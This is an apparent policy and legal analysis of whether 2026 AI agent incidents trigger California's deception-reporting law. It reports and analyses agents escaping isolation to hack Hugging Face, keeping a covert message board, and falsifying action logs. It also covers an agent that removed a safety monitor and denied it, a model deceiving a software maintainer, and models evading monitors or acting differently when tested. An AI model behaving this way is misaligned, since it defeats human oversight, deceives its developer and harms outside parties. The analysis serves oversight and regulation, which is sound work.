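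The direct damage was limited. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. OpenAI also found that its models had used four accounts on other online services during the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems and had begun to contain it before speaking with OpenAI. OpenAI says its security team also discovered the unusual activity internally, but KQED reported that Hugging Face had shut the attack down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused an outage in a shared internal system, and the company opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations and replaced the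 affected system, and the replacement erased an earlier message board. It approved a restart on 7 July. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May.

Hugging Face told the public about the breach on 16 July, without naming the source. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

### Hidden messages and falsified records

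OpenAI first described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day.

The outside investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, records of an agent's reasoning and actions. One agent, in its reasoning, called the message board a "covert mailbox among agents". At least 20% of the agents in these transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. Some developed a way to make the record show one action while they carried out another, and shared the method on the board. The investigators found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%.

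All the false entries that the investigators found were small, obvious trials, less elaborate than the phrase "falsified logs" suggests. For example, an agent ran a harmless command to check that the record would show a made-up result. Other agents aimed to erase the evidence that they had seen a forbidden code. The investigators found no case in which an agent succeeded, but they could not rule one out.

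In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that discussed tampering in their visible reasoning always wanted to trick the automated scorer, "not humans". They showed little interest in disguising this reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too.

The inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI set, and the investigators spent six days at the company. They agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour and not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion or the company's response. They did not examine the message boards that agents had used during training since May, or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they marked it. They took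 no payment for the work.

There was so much material that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of it. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and worried that its summaries made the deception look more innocent than it was. They noticed no lies in its analysis but doubted that they would have detected one. Their count of 96 is probably best treated as a minimum, because the most skilful falsifications would have been the hardest to find.

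### The five elements applied to the breach

Arnold and Llerena applied the clause in July, five weeks before these findings came out. They thought the breach might have met one or more of the elements, but that it was much less clear that it met all of them. The August findings strengthen the case on some elements and complicate it on others.

The models involved were almost certainly frontier models. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of OpenAI's most capable public models, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal research model as comparable to it in scale. The law covers unreleased models, so it doesn't matter that OpenAI never intended to sell the research model.

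In July, it was unclear whether the models had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena argued that the models might have, since they tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information after getting around its restrictions. It is now clear that the models communicated without OpenAI's knowledge and that some of them falsified records.

The message board is the weaker evidence of deception. The agents did not report it, but they are not known to have told OpenAI anything false about it. A regulator could still argue that their silence was misleading, because OpenAI had isolated the agents and so had good reason to believe they were not in contact.

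The false entries are stronger evidence, since each one misstated what an agent had done. OpenAI could reply that the agents meant to fool a piece of software, a scorer that did not exist. But if the scorer had existed, it would have been OpenAI's, and the company would have relied on its scores to judge how dangerous its models were. A better argument is that the agents were only practising, although they were practising on real records. On balance this element is probably met, since a deceptive technique need not succeed.

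The link between the deception and a safeguard is harder to establish. The agents broke through their isolation, and no lie to OpenAI is known to have helped them. Their deception was aimed at the scorer. A test scorer is not ordinarily a form of monitoring, but the agents imagined one that would read through their actions looking for cheating, as a monitor does. However, the clause protects the monitoring "of its frontier developer", and OpenAI had no such scorer. A regulator would do better to rely on the activity record. That record existed, OpenAI's staff and outside investigators later depended on it, and the agents set out to corrupt it to get a passing score.

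The evaluation exception probably does not apply, as Arnold and Llerena suggested in July. The investigators concluded that the impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, so the test did provoke the behaviour. But OpenAI had included those tasks by accident, so it had not designed the test to provoke cheating and could claim the exception only under the broad reading.

The risk condition is harder to satisfy. The breach injured nobody and cost little, and Arnold and Llerena thought it fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. Later evidence makes the condition somewhat easier to meet. The law lists an attack on another company's computers with no meaningful human oversight as dangerous conduct. Nvidia agreed in September to buy the company that was attacked for $12.93 billion, according to Singh in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to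 OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. A destructive attack on a company that valuable could conceivably cause billion-dollar losses.

The attack also seems to have changed what OpenAI and outside experts believed about the danger. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that the incident implied that previously theoretical capabilities "do apply in real-world settings". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, and that some agents sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the rest. More than 90% of the agents on the board during the attack joined it, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot", giving a personal opinion in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

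But the clause requires the deception itself to happen "in a manner that demonstrates" increased risk. Nearly all the alarming evidence concerns the hacking and the cooperation between agents, while the known deception consists of small trials. OpenAI could accept that the breach revealed a much greater danger and still deny that the false entries did. A regulator's best answer is that the breach and the false entries were parts of one project. The agents broke into Hugging Face to find out what a convincing false record would need to look like, so the attack shows how far they would go to deceive.

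The evidence available by late August somewhat favors the argument that OpenAI had to report the breach. A company could have concluded in good faith that it did not have to, and on the facts public in July that argument would have been the much stronger one.

The timing makes this worse. OpenAI had discovered the breach by 21 July at the latest, so a 15-day period starting then would have ended on 5 August. It agreed the terms of the outside inquiry on 29 July, and the findings came out three weeks after the 5 August deadline. OpenAI's own staff may have found the false entries sooner. If "discovery" means discovering the deception, and not just the break-in, the period would have started when they found those entries, and only the company knows that date.

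### The hearing of 10 August

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services gave his provisional view at the Assembly hearing on 10 August, before most of this evidence was public. He said the breach fell short of the law's thresholds. OpenAI had described the message board at the conference on 5 August, but the outside investigators' account of the falsified records did not appear until 26 August.

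The office later told Mission Local that the law does not cover every cybersecurity incident. That is fair, but it does not explain why the law did not cover this one. If the evaluation exception is read narrowly, only the risk condition would be a sound reason for excluding the incident.

The office does not appear to have published its reasoning since, or said whether the August findings changed its view. It advised on recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that these would widen incident reporting and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The recommendations suggest that the administration considers the present duty too narrow, but they need legislation and would not settle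 whether OpenAI should have reported in July.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her committee took up the law again at an oversight hearing on 27 October, where members questioned company executives about cases in which their companies had lost control of agents. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that Bauer-Kahan promised a package of bills for the next session.

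No report under the deception clause is publicly known, but the reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. The public therefore cannot yet tell whether companies have had nothing to report, have reported in confidence or have ignored the law. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach, but did not say whether these included the Office of Emergency Services.

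### The agent that denied removing a monitor

The two cases OpenAI disclosed in October were much smaller. In one, an agent silenced security alerts, and in the other, an agent removed a safety monitor and later wrongly denied doing so.

The agent that silenced the alerts is not known to have deceived anyone, so the clause does not cover it, however serious the loss of the alerts was. The agent that denied removing the monitor is the real case most like the invented one in which an agent switched off its log, because the company lost a safeguard and received a false statement about it.

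This case avoids several difficulties with the Hugging Face breach. The agent made its false statement to its developer, not to an imagined scorer. The safeguard was clearly part of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could not claim the evaluation exception on either reading, because the agent was doing ordinary work.

Two questions remain about the denial. The first is whether the agent still had access to the facts when it answered, which should be clear from its records. The second is whether it was trying to keep the removal hidden. If it was, the lie helped to subvert monitoring even though the monitor was already gone, because engineers who believed the lie had less reason to restore it.

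The risk condition is the main obstacle. The agent attacked nobody and may only have been over-persistent. But an agent that can edit the company's code could do considerable harm if nobody were watching it. If an increase in risk is material when it would change what a careful developer does next, this increase seems to have been material, because OpenAI began further tests.

If the Hugging Face breach fails the clause, it is because the evidence of deception is only modest, although the evidence of danger is strong. The false denial is a much clearer case of deception, but it would fail because it reveals less about danger. A cautious company would have reported both, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have found grounds to leave out either.

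### Break-ins without known deception

Other incidents involved unauthorised access but, as far as the public knows, no deception. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California's attorney general also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites that month, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

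On these facts, OpenAI had nothing to report to California, because the agent is not known to have deceived the company or injured anyone. A foreign government's health data portal is a sensitive target, but the target's sensitivity does not affect whether the law requires a report.

Several other cases look similar, but none of the reports cited here describes a model deceiving its developer. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta has also disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems, according to Mission Local. In September, OpenAI said its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney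 general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

That may only mean that nobody has looked closely enough. In July, the Hugging Face breach also looked like a break-in without deception. The false entries became public because OpenAI gave outsiders access to the transcripts, and the investigators needed three visits and about $400,000 in free computing credits to make sense of them. A company that stopped its inquiry once it knew which systems an agent had entered might never discover that it had a reportable incident.

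The table sets out how the cases compare on the public evidence.

| Element | Hugging Face, as known in July | Hugging Face, as known by late August | Monitor removed, then denied | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Probably | Probably |
| Deceptive technique against the developer | Unclear | Probably, though only in trials | Yes, if the agent had the facts | None known |
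| Used to subvert controls or monitoring | Unclear | Arguable, because agents corrupted real records | Probably, if the denial was meant to hide the removal | No |
| Outside the evaluation exception | Yes, on the narrow reading | Yes, on the narrow reading | Yes, on either reading | Does not arise |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Arguable | Arguable | Does not arise |

### The attorney general's investigation

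The state has learned much more about OpenAI's incidents through its attorney general, Rob Bonta. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described this as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies, and a coalition of 15 state attorneys general has asked OpenAI for information about the breach.

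Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. According to Xinhua, the complaint states that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) put the published total at 19 a month earlier, most of them from May or June. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported the 80 incidents itself and that they are not all confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have involved deception and others probably did not, so the total does not show how many reports OpenAI owed the state. It does show that the company considered more than 50 publicly undisclosed incidents serious enough to list for investigators.

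California's complaint against OpenAI treats models' deception of monitors as a danger to the public, although in August another part of the state government, the Office of Emergency Services, considered the best-known example too minor to report. The complaint alleges that OpenAI developed models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and it cites the October monitoring cases. The two positions are compatible, because a model can deceive a monitor without meeting the risk condition.

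OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and continued to share information with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

News coverage describes two claims by the attorney general against OpenAI, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. It mentions no allegation that OpenAI broke its duty to report, which only he can sue over. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements to the public as well as unlawful conduct, and a nuisance claim allows him to ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models. Neither claim requires him to prove all five elements of the deception clause.

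The choice may mean lower penalties. The state is asking for $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum penalty for a single failure to report. The state may count violations differently, and it is also seeking any profits OpenAI made from the conduct, which could be far larger.

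## How a developer or a regulator could prove it

If California's attorney general sued a developer for failing to report a deception, he would have to prove that the deception had happened and that the developer had discovered it more than 15 days earlier. In a civil case, he would normally have to show that each was more likely true than not. The developer has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether to file a short report. But both would rely on much the same evidence, and the developer holds most of it.

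In the invented case, the engineer still has to rule out a software fault and find out whether the agent had the facts when it wrote that logging had run throughout.

### Action logs

An action log lists the commands an agent ran, the files it opened and the data it sent. It is usually the best evidence of what happened, and it can show that an agent's account of its work is false. Servers and networks often keep their own records, which may fill gaps in the log.

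Records of this kind exposed an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In late July 2026, it ran one hacking test 122 times across seven models. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems and contained the incident within about an hour (Shivam, 2026, *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*). Agents had acted against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Nine were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, posed as several people to win the maintainer's approval and, when somebody objected, edited its earlier messages to look harmless.

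The model deceived the maintainer, not its developer, so the deception clause would not cover the episode. But a record of such edits is strong evidence of concealment, and investigators can read it without having to determine what the model believed.

Logs are weaker evidence of an agent's purpose. They are also unreliable if an agent can alter them, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do, and they are useless if nobody searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models entering outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case among them, from January.

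Monitors that see only a model's actions may also be getting less effective. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that recent models told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes got past such a monitor more often than earlier models had.

### Visible reasoning

A model's visible reasoning can show why it acted, which a log does not record. If the invented agent had written that the engineer would be less likely to check a summary that mentioned logging, the company would have little left to investigate.

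The reasoning often contains no such evidence. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* studied models that took forbidden shortcuts in hacking tests. Every model tested tried to cheat some of the time, and many did not discuss the cheating in their reasoning. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, adjusts how much reasoning it writes for each action, and it rarely wrote any for the actions that counted as cheating.

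Reasoning can also be present but misleading. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why Mythos 5 had attacked the software maintainer. The model had often stated, on poor grounds, that he was a simulated character. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was himself an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on, and called this motivated reasoning. A monitor that reads such a passage may accept the excuse. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed one of its incidents for this reason.

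A developer can also damage this evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes one such case at Google. During a training run, the company penalized the model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the company's safety report, that Google says it avoids training its models against its monitors.

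Models are becoming harder to monitor even without such accidents. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well overseers could monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning.

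An incriminating passage in an agent's reasoning deserves much more weight than a clean record. A company that finds no mention of deception there has not shown that none occurred, and a regulator shouldn't accept a clean record as a reason for failing to report.

### Questioning the model and repeating the run

The engineer could ask the agent whether it turned off the log, but its answer may not be reliable. When UK AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit them, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was permitted, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

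The engineer should question the agent while it still has access to its earlier commands, because otherwise its answer may be a guess. Even a false answer can be useful evidence, since it may itself be an act of deception, as when an OpenAI agent denied removing a monitor.

Repeating the run is slower but more informative, because investigators can change one condition at a time. Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their earlier work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited this summary, adding as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of editing, or 225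 per model, and none of the actions reached the real internet.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A developer could adapt this method to the invented agent by restarting copies of it from just before it wrote its summary. The developer would ask some copies directly about the log and have the others write the summary as before. If the first group said that the log was off and the second reported that it had run throughout, the agent probably didn't write the false sentence out of ignorance. The developer could then tell a third group that nobody would act on the summary. If those copies reported the gap, that would suggest that the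 agent wrote the false sentence to stop someone from intervening.

The method has limits. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may work better on direct questions than on long tasks, so a model's answers and actions can differ without any plan to conceal. The result also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

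A small number of reruns can also miss a rare behaviour. If an agent repeats its deception in 1% of runs, 25 reruns would miss it about 78% of the time, and 225 would miss it about 10% of the time. A company that saw no deception in 25 reruns could not safely conclude that the first event was a software fault.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently in a rerun if it recognises that it is being tested. In one UK AISI evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as people intend).

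This makes good results hard to interpret. When Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The newer model may be much better behaved, but it also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

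Järviniemi and colleagues met the same problem when they built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5, two later Anthropic models. But the later models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, so the researchers could not tell how much of the drop came from better behaviour.

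Suspicion of being tested may sometimes make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that reasoned a great deal about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The effect of suspicion seems to depend partly on what purpose the model infers for the test.

Misbehaviour should count as evidence even if the model thought the setting was artificial. Mythos 5 was wrong about the maintainer, and OpenAI has found models reasoning that they are in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence in either case. A company would be ignoring that advice if it dismissed the invented agent's false sentence because the agent had seemed to think it was in a test.

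### Measuring internal activity

As it works, a model produces a very large set of internal numbers, only some of which affect the text that people read. A probe is a small program that checks those numbers for a pattern, such as one that tends to appear when the model writes something it would elsewhere treat as false. In principle, a probe could detect a deception that appears in neither the reasoning nor the log. According to Mowshowitz, Google lists probes among its safety filters for Gemini 4 Argon.

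To build and test a probe for deception, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive, so they have to define deception first. A probe trained on staged lies may respond to fiction or role-play instead, and may miss kinds of lies that its makers left out of the examples. UK AISI concluded in December that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. For now, a probe's result would be a reason to investigate, but a court would probably give it little weight by itself.

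A developer can usually recalculate the model's internal values after an incident by feeding the saved text back through the same version of the model, so it does not need to have had a probe running at the time. If it has deleted that version or kept only part of the text, it has lost the evidence.

### Outside investigators

Outside investigators have less reason than the company to prefer an innocent explanation. Outsiders made the falsified records in the Hugging Face breach public. UK AISI and Anthropic ran parallel inquiries into the July incident at UK AISI and compared findings. A few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. UK AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

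Outsiders can also test whether a company would notice a deception. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported that outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and that the company had not been monitoring some of its training.

These inquiries depended on companies' agreement, without which outsiders may see very little. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries of the reasoning, and that even the complete text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. UK AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Investigations may become harder, according to *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which draws partly on interviews with 25 experts from developers, governments, charities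 and universities. If they do, access will matter more.

### A million runs and ten deceptions

In this invented example, a developer runs its agents a million times, and in 10 of those runs an agent deceives the developer about a safeguard. The developer's monitor catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs. It flags 8 of the 10 deceptions and about 1,000 of the 999,990 runs without one. Of the roughly 1,008 flagged runs, 8 involve real deception, which is fewer than 1 in 100.

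The monitor in this example is good, and most of its flags are wrong only because deception is so rare. If a reviewer needed half an hour for each flag, reviewing them all would take about 500 hours, or three months of one person's work. The table adds two stages, also invented, in which reviewers read every flag and investigators then check other logs and repeat the runs.

| Stage | Real deceptions left | False alarms left | Chance that a given case is real |
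|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 999,990 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 8 | About 1,000 | Under 1% |
| Upheld by reviewers | 7 | 20 | About 26% |
| Confirmed by other logs and reruns | 6 | 1 | About 86% |

Each stage makes the remaining cases more credible but loses real ones, so four of the ten deceptions are lost by the last one. The company could not know this from its own results, because it would see only the cases it caught. Even the 80% catch rate would be an estimate based on examples people had already identified. UK AISI checked its cheating monitor against such examples and still treats its counts as minimums.

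Anthropic used this filtering in an enlarged search of its own records. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the four known cases of unauthorised access and no others as serious. The first scan was deliberately broad, and a flag did not imply wrongdoing, but there were still 2.3 million flagged transcripts for each of the four cases.

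### When the clock starts

California gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. An automatic flag can hardly count as discovery, because on the figures above the company would have to file about 1,000 mistaken reports along with 8 real ones. But if discovery requires certainty, a company can gain time by investigating slowly.

Suppose the monitor flags the invented agent's run on 1 March. A reviewer opens it on 6 March and finds the gap in the log and the false sentence. On 10 March, a second log and some reruns rule out a software fault. On 20 March, the company's safety team concludes that the event demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

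| Law or bill | Earliest plausible start | Report due | Latest plausible start | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 6 March | 21 March | 20 March | 4 April |
| New York and Illinois | 6 March | 9 March | 20 March | 23 March |
| Moran's bill | 6 March | 13 March | 10 March | 17 March |

The state deadlines vary by two weeks depending on when the clock starts, mostly because of the risk condition. Deception counts as a critical safety incident only if there is increased risk, so a company can argue that it has not discovered an incident until it has finished assessing the risk. Moran's bill has no risk condition for deception, so a company could not make that argument, and the range shrinks to four days.

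The better reading of the Californian text is that a company discovers an incident when it learns the facts that make the event reportable, even if it has not yet classified it as one. On that reading, the reporting period would start no later than 10 March if the company knew by then how much access the agent had. A court could read the text differently.

New York's wording gives a company less room to wait, because the clock can start as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Managers could not stop it by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. Reasonable belief has no fixed percentage, though. People could disagree about whether a 26% probability is enough after the reviewers have upheld a case, but 86% would leave little room for disagreement.

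Moran's bill in the House of Representatives uses the phrase "knows, or reasonably believes". Read literally, this requires somebody at the company to hold the belief, which makes it slightly easier to avoid than New York's test. The bill makes up for this by letting the company report only what it knows at the time and requiring it to send further reports as it learns more. In California, such updates are optional.

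None of the three tests clearly covers a deception that a company would have found if it had looked. In the incidents that became public last summer, detection took at least several days and sometimes weeks or months, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Anthropic's fourth case went unnoticed from January to August. It involved no known deception of the company, but if it had, a 15-day period running from discovery would have started about seven months after the event. Federal health-privacy rules avoid this problem by treating a data breach as discovered on the first day a company would have known of it with reasonable diligence.

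### What a regulator could check

The reporting section of California's law neither lets the Office of Emergency Services demand logs nor requires companies to keep them. A report must state when the incident happened but not when the company discovered it, so officials can't tell from the report whether it arrived on time. Moran's bill would require a report to give the date or approximate period of discovery, and would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to produce material it had left out.

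The most useful record for checking the date of discovery would probably be the alert's history, showing when the monitor raised the alert, who opened it, what they wrote and when they closed it. To check whether a deception occurred, officials would need complete transcripts, copies of logs that the agent could not alter, and the version of the model involved. California's attorney general can already seek such material by subpoena, as he has done with OpenAI, but a subpoena cannot recover records that a company never kept.

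A regulator could also check how well the monitoring works. Suppose auditors stage 50 deceptions and the company's monitor catches 40. That suggests a catch rate of 80%, so if the company has found 8 real deceptions, there were probably about 10. The estimate would be too low if real deceptions were harder to spot than staged ones, but the test would still expose a company that reported nothing because its monitor caught nothing.

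Illinois is the state best placed to try this, because its law requires audits. To uncover a missed deception, an auditor would need to sample closed alerts and test the monitor, not just compare the company's written procedures with the statute. Companies could help by publishing more about their models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* sets out five conditions for useful monitoring of visible reasoning and proposes one indicator that developers could disclose for each. Those indicators would help a regulator judge how much weight to give a transcript that shows no deception.

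Employees may be the only people who can reveal a deception that their company found and decided not to report. They can tell the attorney general which alert to ask for, and their reports are exempt from California's public records law. But the state's AI whistleblower rules protect only "covered employees", who work on the risk of such incidents. An engineer who noticed a gap in the log might not qualify if her job was only to maintain the software.

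California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, so it would give her some protection if she believes the company has missed its deadline. But she may have no breach to report if the company is still within its 15 days or has decided that the risk condition is not met. The AI rules also protect a covered employee who warns of a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken the law.

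The general law is written for employees, so it may not help the outside testers whom the AI rules leave unprotected. A tester who found an unreported deception would first have to check whether their contract with the developer allowed them to tell the state.

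## Treating deception as one source of systemic risk, as the European Union does

In the American states, a company has to decide whether its model deceived it before it can know whether it must report. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable models to manage those models' risks continuously, which includes considering a model's capacity or tendency to deceive. Developers must also report serious incidents, but the Act defines these by the resulting harm and has no deception clause.

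Most of the detail is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It sets out ten commitments on safety and security that a company can adopt to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

### Systemic risk and serious incidents in the Act

Article 3 of the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale, for example through the many products that other firms build on one model. The definition sets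 no numerical minimum like California's 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it can cover harms that California's law does not.

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their models, including by simulating attacks, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect the models against theft and intrusion. They must also track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay.

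A serious incident, also defined in Article 3, is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Deceiving the developer is not on the list. The hypothetical agent that hid a gap in its log caused none of the listed harms, so its conduct was not a serious incident.

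LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains why the Act's definition of a serious incident fits models badly. The Act originally covered AI systems, which are models set up for a particular use. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and relied on the existing definition without adapting it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) does not solve this problem, because it covers only a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems.

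### Where deception appears in the Code

Samwald and colleagues define deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. They include behaviour that serves the goal of evading oversight, such as when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. This definition is close to the functional one that Park and colleagues proposed, and it does not require proof of intent. Anyone can be the deceived party, so a lie to a customer or an outside evaluator counts as much as a lie to the developer.

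A single false sentence might not be systematic, but this matters much less than it would in California, because no deadline starts when a model meets the definition. The Code lists deception mainly as a possible source of systemic risk. The capabilities it lists include deceiving, evading human oversight and recognising an evaluation. The propensities, meaning a model's tendencies, include using its capabilities to deceive and colluding with other models.

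The Code names deception as one cause of loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Every company that signs the Code must assess this risk for every model it covers, along with risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. A company therefore has to consider whether its model could deceive overseers, even if nobody has caught it doing so.

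### What the developer has to do about it

Under the Code, a company first works out how a deceptive model could lead to a loss of control, then tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It compares the result with limits it has set for itself, leaving a safety margin in case safeguards are "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and repeat the assessment before continuing to develop, sell or use the model.

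Before releasing the model in the EU, the company must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold. It includes the results of relevant tests and, for each test, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs.

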